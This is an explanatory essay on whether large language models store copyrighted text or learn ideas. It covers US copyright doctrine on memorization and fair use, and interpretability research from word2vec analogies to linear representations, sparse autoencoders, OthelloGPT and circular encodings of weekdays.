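# Do large language models work with ideas or reproduce text, and why does it matter for copyright?

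## The question, and the technical and legal background

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Developers train it on an enormous body of existing writing, much of it under copyright. Copyright gives authors control over how they expressed something, but not over the ideas and facts they expressed. Some people therefore argue that a model learns ideas from its training text, and that nobody owns those ideas. Others answer that the model stores the text itself, including text under copyright.

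US courts have been hearing this argument since 2023. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, quotes both sides. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI's GPT models had memorized its articles. Its lawyers showed GPT-4 continuing the text of a *Times* investigation of the city's taxi trade for several paragraphs, with only scattered changes of wording, and concluded that the model's parameters "encode retrievable copies" of many works. OpenAI called the newspaper's prompts misuse, "not typical or allowed user activity". Anthropic, sued by the music publisher Concord over its Claude models, argued that Claude stores "statistical correlations" about language and not the texts themselves.

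These parties were partly talking about different things. The *Times* pointed to an output and drew a conclusion about the stored model. OpenAI talked about the user's prompt, and Anthropic about the stored model alone. Sorting out these claims requires some knowledge of how the program runs.

### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model processes and produces text one token at a time or many at once, but always in these units. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that partly reflects its meaning and grammar. These vectors go into a neural network, a stack of layers that each do arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The list of numbers a layer computes for a token is called an activation. Because the layers mix in information from the surrounding tokens, the activation for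 "bank" in a sentence about a river differs from the one in a sentence about a loan.

The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "once upon a", a model whose training text included fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability. Cooper and Grimmelmann write the model as a function, f_θ : Vʲ → P(V), which takes a sequence of j tokens from the vocabulary V and returns a probability distribution over V. A separate sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text. It either picks the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. The computation then runs again on the longer text. A page of chatbot prose takes hundreds of these rounds, and with a weighted draw the same prompt can lead to quite different pages.

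The θ in the formula stands for the model's weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that set how strongly each part of one layer influences the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly has the model predict real text and adjusts every weight that contributed to a wrong prediction. After training, the weights stay the same whatever a user asks for, and a company can save them to a file, copy the file and sell it. The model computes activations as it processes a text, and they differ with every text. The output is the wording the model produces.

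### Three questions in one

The question of whether a model works with ideas or reproduces text may therefore be about what its weights store, what its activations compute, or what its outputs reproduce, and the answer can differ for each.

Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Its database holds an image of every page of the books Google has scanned. A searcher sees only snippets of an eighth of a page, and Google permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one full page in ten. Anyone who judged the database by its outputs would badly underestimate what it stores.

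Verbatim output does not always show that a model's weights store the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat lines from the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and then a parody they had just made up about spice and a diner. It repeated both verbatim. Because the words were in the prompts, the exercise gives no evidence that the weights store the monologue.

A model's activations may represent something quite abstract when it answers a question about a novel's theme, yet the same weights may also produce the novel's first page word for word. All large generative models memorize some of their training data, as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, and the useful ones also generalize well beyond it. A researcher who finds either concepts or memorized text in a model therefore has not ruled out the other.

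The word "pattern" tends to blur the distinction between ideas and expression. AI companies and some scholars describe models as learning only patterns, which can suggest that they learn only ideas. Cooper and Grimmelmann object that patterns come at every level of detail. An image model may learn that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide, a pattern nobody owns. It is also a pattern that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model that has learned enough patterns of this kind contains the text of the book.

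The probability that a model will produce a given passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a passage has fifty tokens. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of 50 percent, the chance of getting the whole passage is less than one in a quadrillion. If it gives each one 99 percent, the chance is about 60 percent. Both models contain only statistics about what comes next, but in the second case those statistics effectively encode the passage. Anthropic's description of Claude can therefore be accurate without settling whether Claude can reproduce a particular song or book.

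### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's proposed definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. Regurgitation is narrower, because the model must actually output such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user deliberately caused. The *Times* alleged regurgitation without saying whether it had tried to obtain the copies. OpenAI replied, in effect, that it had.

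Memorization is a property of a model's weights, while regurgitation and extraction happen in its output. Extracting a text therefore shows that the model memorized it, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a better method may later succeed. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare memorized text to the writing on papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The scrolls still contained their texts, though nobody could read them until scholars applied tomography and machine learning.

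The economist Tyler Cowen has mocked the inference that a model must have stored any text it can output. He says that someone who measured a toothpick finely enough and converted the number into letters could find today's *New York Times* in it, and asks whether the newspaper should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that whoever measures the toothpick must already have the article to know where to look, so all the information comes from the "prompt". GPT-4, by contrast, continued with sentences that its prompt did not contain. Their reply seems right for long and distinctive passages, but it is less persuasive for short or formulaic ones, which a model might well produce without having stored any one source.

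However, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that machine-learning researchers commonly use "memorization" and "regurgitation" interchangeably. They also warn that "learn" and "memorize" are terms of art. An actor memorizes a script on purpose, but the training process treats the passages a model ends up memorizing the same as any others.

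The definition also excludes much that an author might object to. Imitating an artist's style does not count as memorization. Neither does an AI-generated picture, reproduced by Cooper and Grimmelmann, of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident. The picture is not a near copy of any training image, but the character is plainly recognizable, and the resemblance may matter in court. A model could therefore produce infringing work even if every test found no memorization.

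### What copyright protects

Congress distinguished ideas from expression in section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. Copyright never protects an "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form it takes in the work. It doesn't protect facts either. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as its example.

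"Concept" has different meanings in the statute and in the machine-learning literature. In the statute, a concept is distinct from the author's expression of it and is not protected. In machine learning, a concept can be almost anything that a model represents, including a protected character such as Scrooge McDuck. A finding that a model represents concepts therefore does not show that it represents only unprotected ones.

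Whether a model can be a copy of a work depends first on section 101 of the U.S. Code. It defines a copy as a physical object in which the work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, either directly or with the help of a machine. An object can therefore be a copy even if nobody can read it directly. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the music on it, but Congress changed the rule for piano rolls the next year. In its 1976 report on section 102, the House committee called distinctions of that kind "artificial and largely unjustifiable". The fact that people cannot read a model's weights therefore does not by itself prevent the model from being a copy, although scholars still dispute whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized.

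Fixation also requires the embodiment to be stable enough to last for "more than transitory duration". A file of weights on a disk easily meets that requirement. Activations look like much weaker candidates, since the same House report excludes reproductions that a computer's memory captures only momentarily. The report is a committee's commentary, not the statute, but it suggests that activations will seldom be copies themselves.

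Section 106 of the U.S. Copyright Act lists what only the copyright owner may do or authorize. The rights that matter most here are to reproduce the work in copies and to prepare derivative works, such as translations, abridgments and film versions. Both rights cover more than the exact words. The House committee wrote that even "wide departures or variations" infringe if they take the author's expression and not merely the ideas. But a derivative work must incorporate some portion of the original, so a detailed commentary on a novel or a piece of music inspired by it would not normally infringe.

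To decide whether a work copies too much of another, US courts ask whether the two are substantially similar in their protected expression, as an ordinary observer would see them. No fixed number of words decides this. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two old cases. In one, the court found that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film. In the other, the judges refused to protect a longer phrase, "most personal sort of deodorant". A computer scientist who reports that a model reproduced fifty consecutive tokens has measured something useful, but not substantial similarity.

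Even substantial copying may be lawful if it is fair use. Under section 107 of the U.S. Code a court must weigh at least four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the work's potential market or value

The House committee thought that no general definition of fair use was possible and that each case must be decided on its own facts. Under the purpose factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. They ask this about each particular use of a work, rather than about the work itself. In its 2023 decision on a Warhol print, the Supreme Court found that using the print on a magazine cover was not transformative, but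 accepted that another use of the same picture could be.

### Where copying can occur

Copying may take place during training, in the model itself, or in the output. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a pre-publication report of May 9, 2025. According to the law firm Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, the Office found that copying can occur in training and in use, and that a model's weights may also infringe.

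Training requires copies no matter what the model ends up storing. Another summary of the Office's report, Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*, lists among these the copies that developers make when they assemble a dataset and the many more they make during training. Developers copy whole works, including their expression, even if the finished model works with concepts, just as someone who photocopies a novel to study its ideas has still copied the novel. What the activations compute is relevant to whether fair use excuses the copying. A developer who can show that the model turns its training text into general concepts has a better claim to a different purpose, and so to fair use, than one whose model mostly reproduces the text.

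Whether the model itself is a copy of a book depends on what its weights store. If someone can reconstruct a substantial part of the book from them, the weights are at least plausibly a copy, and a company that distributes them may also be distributing the book. That does not necessarily make the company liable. Cooper and Grimmelmann note ample precedent for finding fair use when expression stays inside a computer system and never reaches a user.

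Whether an output infringes depends on how its text compares with the protected work. A close retelling may infringe even if it repeats no sentence from the original. Researchers once got ChatGPT to reproduce a verbatim list of the fifty states in alphabetical order, which does not infringe any copyright. Developers also have some control over output that they lack elsewhere, because they can filter out text that matches a known work before it reaches the user. Filtering does not change the model's weights.

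## Analogies computed with word vectors

The best-known evidence that a program can learn concepts from text is a piece of arithmetic from 2013. Later research has weakened this evidence but not eliminated it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose closest remaining word is "queen". The program had seen only text, yet it seemed to have separated royalty from sex and to be able to recombine them, which looks much more like handling ideas than storing sentences.

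### The arithmetic

The vectors come from networks far simpler than a large language model. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two of them, now known as word2vec. The skip-gram version goes through a text word by word and adjusts each word's vector so that it better predicts the words up to ten places before and after. The text has no labels showing what words mean or which words are related. After training, every word in the vocabulary has one fixed vector, usually of several hundred numbers.

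Mikolov had already reported the king–queen result in an earlier paper with Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig:

vec(king) − vec(man) + vec(woman) ≈ vec(queen)

The left-hand side almost never lands exactly on a word, so the program searches the vocabulary for the closest one. It measures closeness by cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, two at right angles have 0, and two that point opposite ways have −1.

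In an invented example, each word has two numbers. The first measures how royal the word is, and the second runs from male (negative) to female (positive). Man is (1, −2), woman is (1, 2), king is (5, −2) and queen is (5, 2). Then king − man + woman is (5 − 1 + 1, −2 + 2 + 2), or (5, 2), which is the vector for queen. Its cosine with queen is 1, against 0.75 with woman and 0.72 with king. The step from man to woman is the same as the step from king to queen, so the four words form a parallelogram. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) points out that cognitive scientists had proposed parallelograms as a model of analogy before word2vec existed.

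One example proves little, so Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 questions covering 14 relations. Five relations are about meaning, such as Athens to Greece or brother to sister, and nine are grammatical, such as walking to walked. An answer is correct only if it is the exact word expected. In one comparison, the skip-gram vectors got 55 percent of the meaning questions and 59 percent of the grammatical ones right. Random guessing from a vocabulary of 82,000 words would get almost none right.

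### What happens without the scoring rule

Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that the program discards the three question words when it searches for the answer. Most of the program's success on the test depends on this exclusion, which seems harmless because a person asked "man is to woman as king is to what?" wouldn't answer "king" either.

Changing one number in the example shows why. "Man" and "woman" occur in many of the same sentences, so their real vectors are fairly close together. If we move woman to (1, −1), the sum becomes (5, −1), which has a cosine of 0.98 with king and only 0.84 with queen. The sum is still very close to king, where the arithmetic started, but the program answers "queen" if king, man and woman are excluded as possible answers.

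Real vectors behave much like this. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test on word2vec vectors without the rule that excludes the question words. The nearest word was the one in king's position in 93 percent of cases and the one in woman's position in another 5 percent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on the same questions fell from 74 percent to 21 percent when they let the program return the question words.

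Linzen also tested how well a program would do without the subtraction. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbor of the singular noun was right 70 percent of the time. Even moving in the opposite direction, by adding singular minus plural, was right 45 percent of the time. The plural questions therefore mostly measure whether "bananas" is close to "banana". But the subtraction does contribute something, since the full arithmetic did better in every category and scored 60 percent over the whole test, compared with about 24 percent for the nearest neighbor alone.

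If a relation were a constant offset, it should work equally well in reverse. Linzen found that accuracy on American cities and their states dropped from 69 percent to 17 percent when he reversed the questions. That is partly understandable, because a state has many cities, which can't all be at the same offset from it. But accuracy on well-known capitals also dropped, from 90 percent to 53 percent, even though a country normally has only one capital.

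The scoring rule has also misled people about social prejudice, which word vectors supposedly reveal by completing "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse". Nissim and colleagues point out that the standard program could not have returned "doctor", because the rule excludes words that appear in the question. When they lifted the rule, the program returned "doctor". They accept that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods have detected, but doubt that this test is a good way to find them.

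### Which relations fail

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, presented a rival method for making word vectors and reported 75 percent accuracy on Mikolov's questions, the best result at the time. However, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, observed that more than half of Mikolov's questions about meaning come from two of the five categories, both of which pair capitals with countries. They built a broader set, BATS, which has an equal number of questions for each of its 40 relations and accepts several answers where more than one is reasonable.

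On BATS, GloVe vectors scored 28.5 percent. Poor training was not the reason, because the vectors that Gladkova and colleagues had trained scored 80.4 percent on the older questions. They also tested vectors derived directly from word counts, which averaged 22.1 percent and found the same relations easy and hard. Some of that model's results were:

| Relation | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
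| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Verb and participle | follow : following | 71% |
| Two-way opposites | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Prefix *re-* | create : recreate | 24% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Whole and part | car : engine | 3% |
| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |
| Suffix *-less* | life : lifeless | 0% |

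The method works well for inflections and capital cities, but badly for synonyms, parts of things and most words formed with prefixes or suffixes. It succeeds a quarter of the time on the male–female relation, the example that made it famous.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, traced much of this to distance. The further the right answer was from the words in the question, the less often the arithmetic produced it. No set of vectors can avoid the problem, since a word takes part in hundreds of relations and can't be close to every word it is related to.

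Analogies also fail because the offsets vary from one word pair to another. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offsets from ten other verb pairs. A person who noticed the prefix "re-" would get the right answer from any of the ten. The offset from "apply" to "reapply" worked, but "acquire" to "reacquire" led to "fiancée", "tell" to "retell" led to "betrothed", and most of the others led to "marries" or "marrying".

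Word vectors can contain the information needed to complete an analogy even when the arithmetic fails. Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that uses many example pairs to learn what the target words have in common, such as being words for women, and then looks for the word of that class nearest to "king". It did considerably better on the same vectors. However, the scoring rule used with the arithmetic makes the information look more neatly organized than it is.

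### Why subtraction works at all

The explanation starts from how often words occur near each other. For a word w and a nearby word c, statisticians define pointwise mutual information as

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the two words appear together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. The PMI is zero if they appear together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often.

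Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec is, in effect, compressing a table of these values. In the form given by Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, training reaches its optimum when

vec(w) · vec′(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

Here vec′(c) is a second vector that the network keeps for each word, used when the word appears as a neighbor, and k is the number of random word pairs the network is trained on for each real pair. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) notes that Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. In practice they have far fewer, so the match is approximate.

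Now write the equation for "king", write it again for "man", and subtract. The setting k cancels, and so does the overall frequency of c:

(vec(king) − vec(man)) · vec′(c) = log [ p(c | king) / p(c | man) ]

The difference between two word vectors therefore records how much more often each possible neighbor appears near one word than near the other. Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe around these ratios. In a corpus of six billion tokens, they found "solid" 8.9 times as often near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as often. "Water" and "fashion", which don't distinguish the two, had ratios of 1.36 and 0.96. The ratios reflect the physical difference between ice and steam, although they come entirely from counting words.

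Suppose that "throne" is fifty times as common near "king" as near "man", and also fifty times as common near "queen" as near "woman". Then king − man and queen − woman have the same dot product with the vector for "throne", log 50, or about 3.9. If the ratios match for every neighboring word, and the neighbors' vectors together span every dimension, the two differences must be the same vector, so king − man + woman equals queen.

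Real ratios never agree perfectly, so Allen and Hospedales prove a version with explicit error terms. The most important one measures how closely the words found around "king" and "woman" together resemble those found around "man" and "queen" together. When the surrounding words are nearly the same for both pairs and the other errors are small, the analogy should hold.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested whether this error is small when analogies succeed. They used a Wikipedia sample of 100 million characters. Only 16 percent of the relevant pairs from BATS appeared together in a five-word window, so they could not calculate the error for most pairs. Where they could, they ranked the supposedly matching pair against every other pair from the 10,000 most common words, and it typically came millions of places down the list. Allen and Hospedales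 assume a corpus large enough to contain all the combinations, which this one was not. But Fournier and Dunbar's word2vec vectors, trained on the same small sample, still did about as well on BATS as expected, so the explanation should have worked there too.

The algebra thus explains where a constant offset would come from, but not most of the correct answers on the test. Closeness and the scoring rule probably account for many of them. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) replaced the test with measures that separate these effects, and found that several popular kinds of word vector encode regular relations, but the regularity is weak. According to Fournier and Dunbar, the offsets for one relation are usually closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though they line up better than the offsets between mismatched words.

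### A concept, or a summary of how people use words?

Rogers and colleagues think that king − man + woman reflects only the distribution of words. They argue that the vectors should not be read as components of meaning, because addition gives the same result in any order. Subtracting "marry" from "remarry" and adding "write" makes some sense, since it should yield "rewrite". Subtracting "marry" from "write" and adding "remarry" is the same sum but makes no sense. It is also unclear whether the difference between "man" and "woman" is supposed to be femaleness, maleness or a change from one to the other.

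The opposite reading accepts all the statistics but holds that word vectors may still capture concepts. Allen and Hospedales quote the linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". If much of what people know about a word is how to use it, then a compact record of its use that carries over to new pairs of words has captured part of its meaning. The ice and steam ratios are facts about English, but they result from ice being solid. The irregularity of the offsets does not settle the question either. Rogers and colleagues themselves observe that people's mental representations of word-formation rules come in degrees, and that the irregularity may make word vectors more like a human vocabulary.

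Analogy scores can't settle whether word vectors capture concepts, because the two sides agree about the scores but disagree about what a concept is. It is reasonable to say the vectors capture concepts for relations where the offsets line up, but only in a limited sense. A program that gets from "Athens" to "Greece" but not from "life" to "lifeless" has picked up some regularities of usage and missed others that any speaker knows.

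What these vectors leave out matters more for copyright. Levy and Goldberg's result implies that the ideal vectors depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Two collections of text with the same pair counts would produce the same ideal vectors, even if their sentences differed. It is hard to see how anyone could recover a paragraph of a novel from these vectors, although a name that occurs in only one series of books would have a vector built entirely from those books. Anthropic's phrase "statistical correlations" would describe word2vec almost literally, but Anthropic was describing Claude, whose weights must also determine which word comes next in a particular passage.

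### From one vector per word to one per context

*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) calls word2vec and GloVe static methods, meaning that each word has one vector wherever it appears. The present and past tenses of "read" share a vector, and the vector for "queen" covers both the monarch and the rock band. In a large language model, each occurrence of a word has its own activation, or contextual vector, so there is no single vector for "king" to subtract from. Nissim and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers working on contextual vectors had already stopped using the analogy test.

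The older results still give some reason to look for similar structure in later models. They show that a network trained only to predict words can learn roughly consistent directions for some relations. Each large model has to be checked separately for such directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review work on the broader claim that models represent concepts as directions. They argue that this claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset, and give GloVe's fall from 75 percent to below 30 percent as one example.

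How often words occur together seems to matter in the later models too. Lee and colleagues cite Merullo and others (2025), who studied two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and found directions for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer combinations such as company and chief executive.

Word2vec also doesn't show whether a model uses such a direction. In the analogy test, the researcher does the subtraction after the network has been trained. A large language model computes its vectors as it produces text, so a researcher can change one partway through and see whether the next words change.

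## Concepts as directions inside large models

Large language models represent many concepts, though probably not all, as directions in the space of their activations. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that they represent concepts this way. If a model has a direction for French, for example, an activation extends further along it when the model represents the text as more French. A researcher could measure how far by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction, or could push the model toward writing French by adding the direction to the activation. Such a direction would be more general than any particular wording, so it would support the view that models learn ideas.

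Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish several versions of it:

- The strong form says that a model represents all its concepts as directions.
- The weak form says that it represents some of them as directions.
- The causal form concerns pairs that differ in one concept only, such as "king" and "queen". It says that the differences between such pairs all point the same way, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

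A linear probe is a classifier that only computes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) introduced the causal form of that hypothesis.

### More concepts than dimensions

An activation in a medium-sized model is a list of a few thousand numbers. A space with that many dimensions has only that many directions at right angles to one another, so a model that gave every concept its own perpendicular direction would soon run out. The superposition hypothesis says that models use directions that are only nearly perpendicular, of which there are far more. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) write the idea roughly as

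x(t) = Σ fᵢ(t) vᵢ

Here x(t) is the activation for a text t, and vᵢ is the direction of concept i. The number fᵢ(t) measures how strongly the concept is present, and it is zero for most concepts in most texts.

Superposition works only when few concepts occur together, so that most of their values are zero. Suppose an activation has only two numbers but must represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative values correctly identifies the first concept. If the first two concepts are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identifies the right two. But if all three are present, the directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the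 same as for a text with none of them.

It also makes the directions hard to find, because no single number in the activation corresponds to a concept. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Training minimizes

‖x − D · ReLU(E · x)‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries)

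The matrix E produces the long list, ReLU sets its negative entries to zero, and the matrix D rebuilds the activation. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalizes the number of nonzero entries in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces this count. Each column of D is a candidate direction for a concept. Training does not specify the concepts, so a person has to work out afterwards what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

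Some of the directions found this way are hardly ideas. Lee and colleagues mention an early example from the small model Pythia-70M, a direction that responds to words beginning with "w". The most famous direction is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and others found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. When they increased its activity, the model began writing about the bridge. They also found directions for deception, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities in code. Deception is a general concept, but a direction can also stand for a particular object such as the bridge, so it need not represent an idea in the legal sense.

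### A model that tracks a game board

The clearest evidence comes from a much smaller model. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player flips a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and others describe training a model called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens names a square. They didn't give the model the rules or tell it that there was a board.

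Li and others then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did this accurately. Linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

However, the linear probes had been looking for the wrong thing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained new ones to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. They tested the probes on 1,000 games that they had kept out of the training data:

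| What the probe reads | Type of probe | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 62–75% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 63–99% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 91–99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game gets 62 percent right, so the first probe added little. A linear probe on an untrained network got at most 37 percent right, so the information came from training and not from the probe.

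The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe finds a concept. Each disc can be assigned +1 if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and each turn +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them together, so it can read "mine" directly and still fail to read "black". The same activations therefore count for or against the hypothesis depending on which concept the researcher asks about.

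Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. For each of 1,000 positions, they changed a disc's owner by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the direction cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

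Late in the game, though, the model often computed the legal moves before probes could read the whole board from its activations. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses shortcuts when few empty squares remain. Still, this small model developed and used a representation of something its training text never described. Othello has an exact board to check the probes against, but most subjects people write about have no equivalent.

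### Pairs of words in LLaMA-2

For ordinary language, Park and colleagues start from the last step of the computation, where the model chooses a word:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

λ(x) is the model's final activation for the text so far, and γ(y) is a fixed vector for each word y that could come next. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

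The difference between the two word vectors therefore determines how the model chooses between them. If "woman" minus "man" and "actress" minus "actor" point the same way as "queen" minus "king", a single direction determines all three choices. Park and colleagues prove that this direction also acts as a linear probe, and that a corresponding direction among the activations can be used to steer the choice.

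One difficulty is that training doesn't fix the angles between word vectors. Stretching every word vector along one axis, and shrinking every activation along it by the same factor, leaves all the dot products and so all the probabilities unchanged. It does change the angles. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with what they call a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and sex, should be perpendicular. They estimate it as

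⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) records how the word vectors spread out across the whole vocabulary.

The researchers tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They took 22 of them from BATS, the set of analogies on which older word vectors had done badly. For each pair of words, they computed the average direction of the other pairs for the same concept and checked whether the pair lined up with it. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, on which the older vectors had also failed almost completely.

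In another test, the researchers gave the model the words "Long live the", for which the most likely next word was "king". As they added more of the male-to-female direction, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five. Adding the direction for capital letters instead did not change how likely "king" was relative to "queen".

Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs cover only the last layer, just before the model picks a word, where activations would be expected to track words closely. The method also needs pairs of single tokens with opposite values. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as a concept that no such pair captures, and adds that one pair can stand for several concepts at once. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*,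 Park and others extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they first appear. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they occur almost everywhere, including where the theory predicts they shouldn't. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. This objection does not explain why the word pairs line up, or why adding a direction turns "king" into "queen".

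### Why the days of the week need a circle

The strong form of the hypothesis fails for the days of the week. Suppose a model represented the day of the week along one direction, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1 and so on up to Sunday at 6. Moving forward one day would mean adding 1, except on Sunday, when it would mean subtracting 6.

No other arrangement on a line does better. If each day is equally far from the next, every step from one day to the next must be +s or −s for some distance s. After seven steps we are back where we started, so the steps must add up to zero. But an odd number of steps of equal size can't cancel out unless s is zero, and then all seven days are at the same point.

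On a circle the problem disappears. Engels and colleagues number the days from 0 to 6 and give day α the position

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Each day is then 51.4 degrees further round than the last. If Monday is day 0, Saturday is at 257.1 degrees. Adding two days, or 102.9 degrees, gives 360 degrees, which is Monday again. Both coordinates are necessary. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a model that used only the first could not tell them apart. The second is different for every day, but it puts them in the order Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday.

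Engels and colleagues found circles like this by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. The days and the months lay on circles in calendar order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the years of the twentieth century also lay on a circle in GPT-2. To test whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of the 144 about months. The researchers then replaced the circular part of one day's activation with another day's position on the circle, and set the rest to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

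They also suggested that the circle is continuous, since "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states arranged in a circle. Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but naming an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "notably dusty" did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push along a different direction that did track the time of day changed it by one to two hours. Even when the prompt left the day uncertain, as in "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly moved toward the center of the circle rather than around it.

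Gupta and colleagues conclude that the curve a researcher draws between the days may not correspond to anything in the model, not that the circle is an illusion. The result might be different for a continuous concept such as color.

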